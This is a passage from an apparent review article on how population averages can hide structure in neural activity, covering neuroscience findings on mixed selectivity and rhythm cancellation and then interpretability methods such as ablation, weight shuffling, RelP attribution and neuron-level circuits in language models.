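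They also calculated the vector every 20 milliseconds. In one example, it pointed in the direction of the coming movement 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. The method also works for finger and wrist movements. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, a 2025 review, describes a study of these movements in which 132 of 176 neurons had a preferred direction and the population vector closely matched the actual movement.

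Sometimes the total amount of activity is informative by itself. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) describes work by Jaegle and colleagues on the inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. The pattern of firing across neurons there identifies the object, and the overall strength of firing predicts how well the animal will remember it.

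### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules, respond to combinations of task variables, such as a particular object shown under a particular rule, and have no simple preferred stimulus. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

A task with two yes-or-no variables, a and b, shows why this might be useful. Suppose one neuron fires when a = 1, another when b = 1, and a third at a rate proportional to a + b. The activity patterns for the four conditions then lie in a plane. A linear readout, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can't pick out the two conditions in which exactly one variable is 1. But if a fourth neuron fires only when both variables are 1, the readout can use a + b − 2ab to pick them out. The patterns no longer lie in a plane, and a linear readout can make all 16 possible yes-or-no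 divisions of the conditions instead of 14. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the patterns occupy.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in recordings from monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order and then take one of two types of memory test, which gave 24 conditions. After the researchers artificially removed each neuron's average preference for one aspect of the task, such as the type of test, a decoder that used the whole population could still recover that aspect.

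As in the earlier two-neuron example with equal class means, the information remained in the combinations of activity. A single linear readout can't fully separate such classes, but a decoder can first identify the complete condition and then look up the aspect of interest.

Rigotti and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the activity occupied by counting the divisions of conditions that linear classifiers could learn. The count was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the animals need the extra dimensions to do the task. Ebitz and Hayden point out that noisier activity could also lower the count by making classifiers fail, and that some mistakes happen when an animal is exploring, which increases noise.

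Later studies also find mixed selectivity but give a more varied picture of its role. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that mixed codes also make information more robust to noise, and tests this on parietal cortex neurons in a task where mixing would not help any linear readout the animal needed. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports both pure and mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of animals that compared two numbers. The neural activity representing their decision, "same" or "different", occupied only a few dimensions, and a decoder for the decision also worked on new pairs of numbers.

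These findings affect which neurons researchers should average. Researchers often select neurons that respond to the variable of interest, then average their activity over trials. According to *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention*, this misses most of the structure in single-cell activity. Ebitz and Hayden note that even neurons with no response to a variable can help decode it. Suppose neuron 1 carries a signal plus noise and neuron 2 carries only the same noise. Subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's recovers the signal perfectly. A difference-in-means direction would give neuron 2 a weight of zero, because its average activity is the same with and without the signal.

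However, a network can have high-dimensional activity while keeping track of only a few variables. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with on-off neurons at random angles around a ring. At any moment, half of the ring is on, and the active half rotates steadily. Two numbers describe the model's state completely, but the on-off patterns do not fit into any fixed number of dimensions. The mean activity is always one half, so it doesn't reveal the rotation. Averages that weight each neuron's activity by the cosine and sine of its angle do reveal it, just as the population vector weights neurons by their preferred directions.

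The team also recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. A few hidden variables could account for the activity when the mice saw moving stripes or no stimulus, but not when they saw natural images.

### How a rhythm can vanish from an average

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons. If a rhythm disappears from such a recording, the neurons may have stopped oscillating, or their oscillations may have started to cancel each other out. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) found both mechanisms in artificial networks, where they could observe every neuron.

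They trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms in response to brief signals. The network's output was the plain average of all the neurons' activity, and training rewarded only the share of the output's power in the right frequency band. To measure cancellation, Yamaguti and Nakamura filtered each neuron's activity to keep one band, then found its amplitude A and phase φ at each moment. (This phase is a position in an oscillation over time, not a shift in a neuron's weights.) They defined the coherence ratio as

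η = time average of |(1/N) Σ A_m exp(iφ_m)| ÷ time average of (1/N) Σ A_m

η is the amplitude of the averaged oscillation divided by the average amplitude of the single neurons. If the amplitudes are all equal, η is the resultant length averaged over time. Its inverse, 1/η, is a cancellation factor for arrows instead of positive and negative numbers.

| Rhythm the network had to produce | Frequency | Coherence ratio in that band |
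|---|---|---|
| Theta | 4–7 Hz | 0.10 |
| Alpha | 8–13 Hz | 0.14 |
| Beta | 14–29 Hz | 0.41 |
| Gamma | 30–50 Hz | 0.52 |

About nine tenths of the theta oscillation cancelled in the average, even while the network was producing theta. The phases were no more aligned than random ones, since a hundred random phases would typically give a ratio of about 0.1. Gamma came mainly from a small group of fast-responding neurons with similar phases.

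The coherence ratio alone can't explain why a rhythm vanished, because it says nothing about the size of the oscillations. Yamaguti and Nakamura therefore also calculated an amplitude ratio for each neuron when the network switched from alpha to beta:

κ = the neuron's alpha amplitude during beta ÷ its alpha amplitude during alpha

A κ near zero means the neuron has stopped producing alpha, while a κ near 1 means it is still oscillating and alpha must have disappeared from the output through cancellation. In seven networks the average κ was at most 0.1, so the neurons had largely stopped producing alpha. In the other 13 it was higher, and the researchers attributed the loss of alpha to cancellation. The networks fell into two well-separated groups, and the coherence ratio separated the same groups, which supports the cut-off of 0.1 even though it seems low.

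In one network of the second kind, 98 of the 100 neurons kept more than half of their alpha amplitude. The average κ was 1.96, so the neurons' alpha oscillations had roughly doubled, even though alpha vanished from the output. The coherence ratio was 0.0002, about 500 times lower than random phases would give, so training must have arranged the phases and amplitudes to cancel almost exactly. Yamaguti and Nakamura describe the phases as dispersing, but random dispersal would not produce this cancellation.

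Two groups of neurons that oscillate at 10 Hz, half a cycle apart, could produce an average that contains beta but no alpha. Their 10 Hz (alpha) waves cancel. If the waves are not perfect sines, they also contain a 20 Hz (beta) component, and these components add up because half a cycle at 10 Hz is a full cycle at 20 Hz. This is only a possible explanation, but it uses the same principle as modular addition, where phases can cancel at φ and agree at 2φ.

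Besides cancellation, the networks sometimes switched between beta and gamma by using different neurons for each rhythm. In one network that used mostly the same neurons for both, the average activity of nearly every neuron shifted. This changed how strongly the neurons responded to one another and raised the network's natural frequency from 27.7 to 34.4 Hz.

The researchers also froze groups of neurons at their average activity, which removed their oscillation but kept their steady effect on other neurons. Freezing the fastest 10% nearly eliminated beta and gamma in the typical network, whereas freezing the slowest 10% left 79% of the beta power and 96% of the gamma power. Theta largely disappeared whichever 10% they froze, so it depended on neurons throughout the network.

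These networks may use cancellation more readily than brains do, because their training rewarded only a plain average. They are also small, and each of their neurons can both excite and inhibit others, unlike most real neurons. The study shows that a rhythm can vanish for two reasons, but not how often each occurs in a brain.

### Weak synchrony with local order

A low value of the order parameter R can also hide order between neighbours. Le (2026), in *Frustrated neurons*, studied a mathematical model in which each neuron is an oscillator described only by its phase, and connected oscillators push each other out of step. Two connected oscillators settle half a cycle apart. Three that are all connected can't all be half a cycle apart, so they settle a third of a cycle (120°) apart. Physicists call this conflict geometrical frustration.

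Le extended the model to 27 oscillators arranged in triangles that share corners, and ran it from a million random starting points. Only about 2.5% of the runs ended with an exact 120° pattern in every triangle. Most of the others got stuck in less regular arrangements. In those, the individual pushes on each oscillator did not vanish but added up to zero, because errors in one triangle offset errors in the next. R was small in both the regular and the irregular examples.

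Le therefore recommends reporting several other measures next to R:

- The triangle moment is |exp(iφ₁) + exp(iφ₂) + exp(iφ₃)| for three connected oscillators. It is 0 for an exact 120° pattern and 3 if the phases are equal.
- Bond frustration is ½(1 + cos(φ₁ − φ₂)) for a connected pair. It is 0 when they are half a cycle apart and 1 when they are in step.
- Chirality gives the direction in which activity passes round a triangle. It is +1 for one direction of an exact 120° pattern and −1 for the other.
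- Overlap compares the final phases of two runs. It is 1 if they match after shifting all the phases in one run by the same amount.

The first three rows of this table follow from the definitions, and the last describes Le's simulations:

| Phases of the 27 oscillators | R | Mean triangle moment | Mean bond frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Random | about 0.2 | about 1.6 | about 0.5 |
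| Exact 120° pattern in every triangle | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Typical irregular end state | small | above 0 | slightly above 0.25 |

The triangle moment is itself a sum of arrows, but it works because three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they are 120° apart. Four such arrows can add up to zero at many different angles. Le shows that four fully connected oscillators settle into two pairs, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The angle between the pairs can take any value, and R is always zero.

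The model leaves out noise, delays and differences between neurons. Le also cautions that inhibition can synchronise real neurons rather than push them out of step. To apply the local measures to a brain, researchers would need to know which neurons are connected and what timing each connection favours.

### What recordings leave out

A brain area can contain hundreds of millions of neurons, so even a recording of 19,000 includes only a tiny fraction of them. A small sample may still be enough to decode a movement. Georgopoulos and colleagues found that the population vector's direction became only slightly more reliable beyond about 150 neurons. These neurons did not have to be recorded at the same time, because each one's average response to a movement was sufficient.

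Exact cancellation is much harder to detect in a sample. Suppose 100 neurons oscillate with equal amplitudes and cancel perfectly. If a researcher misses one of them, the coherence ratio of the rest is 0.01, which is 50 times the value in the network where alpha vanished. If the researcher records half of them, the ratio would typically be 0.10, compared with about 0.14 for 50 neurons with random phases. A partial recording therefore can't reliably distinguish phases that cancel exactly from random ones.

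Recordings also rarely show the weights of a neuron's connections, meaning how strongly it affects the cells that receive its signals. Without those weights, a researcher could not distinguish network A from network B on the seven-hour clock. In the model of the mouse retina, researchers knew every weight, so they could calculate excitation and inhibition along each path.

A successful decoder shows that information is present in the activity, but not that the brain uses it. For example, Ebitz and Hayden note that researchers can decode the value of an option from some brain areas. These signals might guide choices, or they might be a by-product of the computations that produce choices. The population vector raises a similar question, because its weights are preferred directions that the researchers estimated from firing rates. Georgopoulos and colleagues suggest that a neuron's preferred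 direction may reflect the mix of muscle groups it drives, but they did not measure the strengths of those connections. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) argues that tuning to direction explains this activity less well than an account based on how the population's activity evolves over time.

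## Methods that measure each neuron, and their limits

Unlike most neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial networks can read every weight, switch off any neuron and run the network again. This lets them check whether a population summary leaves out something the network depends on.

### A procedure for checking a summary

Suppose a researcher has computed a resultant length or a mean activation and wants to know whether it hides cancellation. A reasonable procedure starts with measurements and ends with interventions:

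1. Report the gross contribution to each output beside the net contribution.
2. Compare the summary with its value for random phases or random signs.
3. Plot the values for individual neurons.
4. Compute relations inside each neuron, such as 2φ−ψ, and only then average.
5. Shuffle the outgoing weights among the neurons and check whether the summary changes.
6. Ablate neurons one at a time and in groups.
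7. Replace the weights with an idealised version and test the network again.

Comparing gross and net contributions shows whether strong effects cancel on a given input, but not why they cancel. Contributions to wrong answers should be measured as well as contributions to right ones, because much more can cancel for wrong answers, as in the modular-addition networks.

Some cancellation also happens by chance. If 100 neurons make contributions of equal size with random signs, the net is typically about ten times one contribution, so a cancellation factor of 10 is unremarkable. Even a factor above 100 would occur on about one input in twelve. A researcher therefore needs to test many inputs before concluding that training arranged the signs. A factor that chance could produce doesn't prove that the arrangement is random, either. In the transformers of Yip and colleagues, the gaps between phases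 looked random, yet the neurons together approximated the integral far better than random phases would.

Plots can reveal patterns that an average removes, such as the two clean lines in Swaroop's networks with tanh activations. But the plot has to show pairs of values from the same neuron, because separate histograms of φ and ψ could not distinguish networks A and B on the seven-hour clock.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* contains a good example of a relation-first average, for networks with separate incoming waves for the two numbers:

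phase error = (1/N) Σ min_q (φ_a + φ_b − φ_c + 2πq)²

Here φ_a and φ_b are a neuron's input phases, φ_c is its output phase, and the whole number q removes complete turns. The error is 0 if every neuron obeys the relation for addition, about 3.3 if the phases are unrelated, and 9.9 if every neuron is off by half a turn. The mean of |sin(2φ−ψ)| can't distinguish neurons that obey the relation from neurons that are off by half a turn. But the formula tests for only one relation. Networks trained to subtract obey φ_a − φ_b = φ_c, so with evenly spread phases they would also have an error of about 3.3, even though their phases are perfectly organised.

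The shuffle tests whether a summary depends on which incoming weights go with which outgoing ones. Network A has three neurons, so there are six ways to pair them with the three sets of outgoing weights. Only the original pairing adds correctly. Two of the others always give answers two hours off, and the remaining three, including network B, are right on one question in seven, the same as guessing. Both phasors and every activation are the same in all six networks. The length of the mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)) is 1 even in the networks that are two hours off, because 2φ−ψ has the same wrong value in every neuron, so a researcher has to check the mean's angle too.

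If a shuffle leaves a summary unchanged while accuracy collapses, the summary omits something that accuracy depends on. A summary that changes may still omit other things. In a network with several frequencies, the shuffle should stay within each frequency group, because otherwise it also mismatches the frequencies.

The four neurons that contribute +5, −4, +3 and −3 show why researchers need to ablate neurons in groups. Removing any one of them changes the output by at least 3, but removing the last two together changes nothing. With redundant neurons, by contrast, only removing the whole group has much effect. Researchers can't test every group, because even 28 neurons form 378 pairs and more than 268 million groups of all sizes. They have to choose groups by some other property, as Liu and colleagues did when they reset positive and negative paths separately. Ablation can show that a group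 affects the output, but not what the group computes. Later layers may also respond to the change.

Replacing the weights, as Swaroop did with square waves and cosines, shows whether a few properties of each neuron are enough to do the task, but not whether the original network's answers depended on those properties alone.

### Separating a rule from memorised errors

An extreme case of that last limit comes from *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, published in May 2026. Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu trained networks with one hidden layer to add on a 113-hour clock, using data in which up to 80% of the labels were wrong. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its outgoing weights and kept only that frequency in all its weights. Even with 80% wrong labels, a large network filtered this way answered almost all new questions correctly. A network built from the discarded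 frequencies reproduced many of the wrong labels but was poor at adding.

The original network had therefore learned the rule, but what it had memorised outweighed the rule in its output. The two filtered networks do not add up to the original, because ReLU acts on a neuron's total input, not on each frequency separately.

Filtering requires knowing that the task involves waves. Liu and Lu wanted a method that does not, so they tried to divide the neurons into one set for the rule and another for the memorised labels. They ranked the neurons by strength:

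strength = max|w| · σ(max|u| + max|v|)

where u and v are a neuron's incoming weights for the two numbers, w its outgoing weights and σ the activation function. With ReLU and no bias, this is an upper limit on the size of the neuron's contribution to any output. Starting with the strongest neurons, they kept the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate validation set. Starting with the weakest, they looked for the smallest set that could reproduce the wrong labels. In wide networks the two sets did not overlap.

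Keeping only the strong neurons improved accuracy on new questions, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did. Filtering only the strong neurons also worked less well than filtering the whole network. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across neurons that also store memorised labels. Discarding neurons probably makes filtering less effective because the weak neurons also carry waves with useful phases, and with fewer neurons the unwanted waves cancel less completely.

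Liu and Lu also replaced ReLU in the trained networks with its mirror image, which turns negative inputs positive and sets positive inputs to zero. This flips the sign of the linear half of each neuron's contribution and leaves the |u| half unchanged. Accuracy on new questions stayed the same or rose, while the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. The rule therefore depends mainly on the |u| half, as it does in networks trained on correct data, while the memorised labels depend on both halves.

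### Tracing neurons in a language model

No formula describes a language model's weights, so researchers have to rely on contributions and ablation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They dispute many researchers' assumption that single neurons make poor circuit components, arguing that earlier comparisons measured the wrong thing.

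A transformer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. A matrix called the down-projection combines their activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated these 4,096 outputs as the neurons, but each output is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations, so contributions from different neurons can already have cancelled out.

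The nonlinear function acts separately on each activation before the down-projection. If we rotated these activations like the axes of a graph before applying the function, the layer would compute something different. No such function acts separately on each coordinate of the layer's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why the activations are better units than the output coordinates.

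They tested this on subject-verb agreement. The model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has", and the researchers measured the difference m between the logits of the two verbs. They scored each neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the highest scores and replaced all the others with their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they then calculated

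faithfulness = (m of circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of full model − m with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means that, on average, the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP outputs. They were somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, but using a different scoring method, RelP, eliminated this difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating only those neurons removed almost all of the preference for the right verb. Neurons are counted separately at each token position, so these 200 come from roughly 459,000 candidates at each position.

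RelP multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model:

1. Run the model normally on the sentence.
2. Treat three kinds of quantity as constants: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps, and a factor in each neuron that depends on its input (the sigmoid part of its activation function).
3. Work backwards from m to find its gradient with respect to each neuron, halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two readings of the same input.
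4. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the sentence and on its partner, here "The secretary near the cars".

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron multiplies readings of 2 and 3 to get 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. Halving that total restores the 6. With this rule and a baseline of zero, the total score stays the same from layer to layer. RelP needs only one backward pass through the model, whereas integrated gradients took ten in these tests.

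Because of the constants, the scores also omit any effect a neuron has on the output by changing which positions later attention heads attend to. Entropy neurons, which act mainly by changing the divisor in the final normalisation step, should get very low scores for the same reason.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". Strengthening or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name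 the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that individual neurons can have specific roles, but the 23 hand-picked neurons don't fully explain the 257-neuron circuit.

### Averages over examples and positions

The scores that Arora and colleagues used for subject-verb agreement are themselves averages over sentence pairs. A neuron that raises m by 2 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half gets a score of zero. The method would leave this neuron out of the circuit, although removing it would change m on every pair.

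An average can also dilute a strong but rare effect. In an additional experiment on 10,000 sums, one neuron in layer 28 had an average score of 3.67% on sums that end in 2 and 0.00% on all others. Its average over all sums is therefore about 0.37%, below the 0.5% cut-off the researchers apply to single prompts. They avoided this by measuring how well each neuron's scores separate one final digit from the rest.

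In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured how much cancellation across token positions affects the choice of components. They scored the connections between components of GPT-2 small on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. They ranked the connections twice, once by adding up absolute scores over all positions and examples, and once by adding up signed scores over the positions in each example before taking the absolute value. The lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different data.

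Cancellation also limits what researchers can learn from summed scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits that might differ in which connections they use or in where in the text they use them. It could not determine how much each cause contributed to the difference, because signed scores can cancel when summed across positions.

Adding up absolute scores avoids cancellation but favours connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one. When Haklay and colleagues instead used the largest absolute score at any position, 17.5% of the top 1% of connections changed. The best remedy is to keep the scores for each example and position separate for as long as possible. Faithfulness is also best measured separately for each example. If the full model has an m of 3 on each of two sentences and a circuit has 1 and 5, the circuit is perfectly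 faithful on average but wrong about both.

### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and this is a common objection to studying them. Polysemanticity makes a neuron hard to describe, but it does not affect the measurement of the neuron's contributions, since a neuron contributes a definite amount to an output whether or not it has a single meaning.

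One response is to split each neuron further. The method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches nearby for vectors that strongly affect the scores of a few tokens and hardly affect the rest. Each vector it finds is a candidate for one of the neuron's meanings. To test a candidate, the researchers had a language model write texts that fitted its description and texts that did not, then checked whether the fitting texts activated the neuron more. Between 46% and 71% of the candidates passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for candidates taken from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for random ones.

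Another reply is that the meaning belongs to a set of neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, such as whether inputs 3 and 6 are both true. Inputs paired in a formula tended to have positive weights to the same few neurons, which the researchers call a code. Each neuron in the code can compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. A neuron may also belong to the codes of other pairs, so it looks polysemantic by itself, but the whole set identifies the pair. The researchers could read these codes from the signs of the weights, without using activations. Most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer.

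Descriptions can mislead even if a unit has only one meaning. Researchers often describe a unit from the inputs that activate it above some cut-off. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that for rarely active units, most of these inputs can lie just above the cut-off, so a small change to the cut-off can replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. The analysis covers features from sparse autoencoders, so using those features instead of neurons doesn't remove the problem. In the experiment on sums, one neuron responded to answers that end in 7, but its automatically generated description was about years in discussions of US presidents.

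### Neurons or learned features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn features that researchers can study instead of neurons, and these features are often easier to name. A transcoder is a separately trained layer that imitates an MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at once.

Learned features reproduce the original activations only approximately, and even small errors matter when the cancellation factor is large. Researchers usually add an error term to make up the difference, but this term has no interpretation. In the tests on subject-verb agreement, circuits made of learned features could include it.

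Adler and colleagues argue more broadly that a circuit of learned features can show which features influence others on a given input, but not what function the original network computes or how. The same criticism applies to a list of neurons with high attribution scores, although those neurons are at least parts of the original network.

Neurons are safer than learned features for checking whether contributions cancel, because neurons' contributions add up without an error term. Learned features are more useful for suggesting what a group of neurons might represent, which researchers can then test on the neurons.

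### Large weights that do nothing useful

Researchers can also misread weights if they don't look at how the network uses them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated how strongly each token, position and transcoder feature directly affects the others and the output, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights". All these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so some of them are side effects of others. The researchers call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

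The token "IN" has its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows it in the training data. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" highest by itself. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The summed scores are therefore more informative here than the highest-scoring token of any single path.

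Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average over the text of Var_p(a)

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and Var_p is their variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, this comes to 0.0002. Adding only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.026, about 130 times as much. A large weight to an implausible token therefore has little effect.

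A weight's effectiveness is a variance, so it is never negative and can't cancel across examples, but it doesn't show whether the weight helps. Helpfulness does show this, but most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. These positive and negative values can cancel, leaving a weight's average helpfulness near zero, as can happen with a neuron's average score.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from around 3.3. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so tens of millions would remain to be interpreted. The researchers suspect a different choice of units would work better than more pruning.

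In one of their examples, two inputs almost completely cancel. A feature that detects new lines in computer code received information about position in the text through its largest positive weights and also through attention. When one of these inputs rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993 on average, and together they never supplied more than about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. Looking only at the largest weights, or at the gross input, would therefore have overestimated the role of position.

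These results show that relying on weights alone is risky, but they are not evidence against measuring contributions on real inputs. The risk is smaller for modular addition because researchers can test every possible input.

### From thousands of plots to an explanation

Measurements of every neuron explain a network only if people can understand them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Researchers studying modular addition solved this problem by grouping neurons by frequency, but most tasks have no such obvious property to group neurons by.

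Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, propose an automatic method. For each neuron in a circuit, they record how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. They compare two neurons by computing the cosine similarity a of their input lists and the cosine similarity b of their output lists, setting negative values to zero and combining them:

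similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If either value is zero, the result is zero. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore count as completely different, and the method tends to put them in separate groups. With 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons within a group had opposite effects on every output token, compared with between 10% and 23% of pairs under three standard clustering methods. Neurons that have opposite effects on only some tokens can still end up in the same group.

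One language model then describes each group using the group's average lists, and another tries to predict those lists from the description. On groups that people had selected for the Dallas question, the predicted output effects had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values when a model wrote the description and 0.65 when an expert did. For inputs, the model's and the expert's descriptions worked about equally well.

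Ablation confirmed some of the descriptions. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", and removing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed one at a time.

ADAG also averages over neurons, but only after separating neurons whose effects would cancel out. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups by hand, and a description that predicts a group's average may not fit every neuron in it.

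### Choosing a measurement

The right measurement depends on the question. Some of the measurements below need only the weights, while others require running the network many times.

| Question | Measurement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a small net contribution hide strong effects? | Gross and net contributions on each input | One backward pass per input with RelP, about ten with integrated gradients |
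| Could the cancellation be due to chance? | The same summary for random phases or signs | Low, with no further runs of the network |
| How do a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights fit together? | Scatter plots and relation-first averages | Low, but the researcher has to guess the relation |
| Does a summary depend on how those weights are paired? | Shuffled outgoing weights | One test of the network per shuffle |
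| Does a group of neurons affect the output? | Ablation singly and in groups | One test per group, with far too many groups to try them all |
| Are a few properties of each neuron enough for the task? | Idealised weights | Low to run, but it needs a theory of what the weights should look like |
| Does a particular weight improve predictions? | Helpfulness | A billion tokens of text for a sample of 1,111 weights in a tiny model |
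| What does a large circuit do? | Automatic grouping and description | Attribution on every prompt, plus many calls to language models |

For large language models, the most practical first steps are to estimate gross contributions and ablate selected groups of neurons. RelP estimates the contributions with little compute, and ablations on the original model can reveal errors caused by RelP's simplifications.
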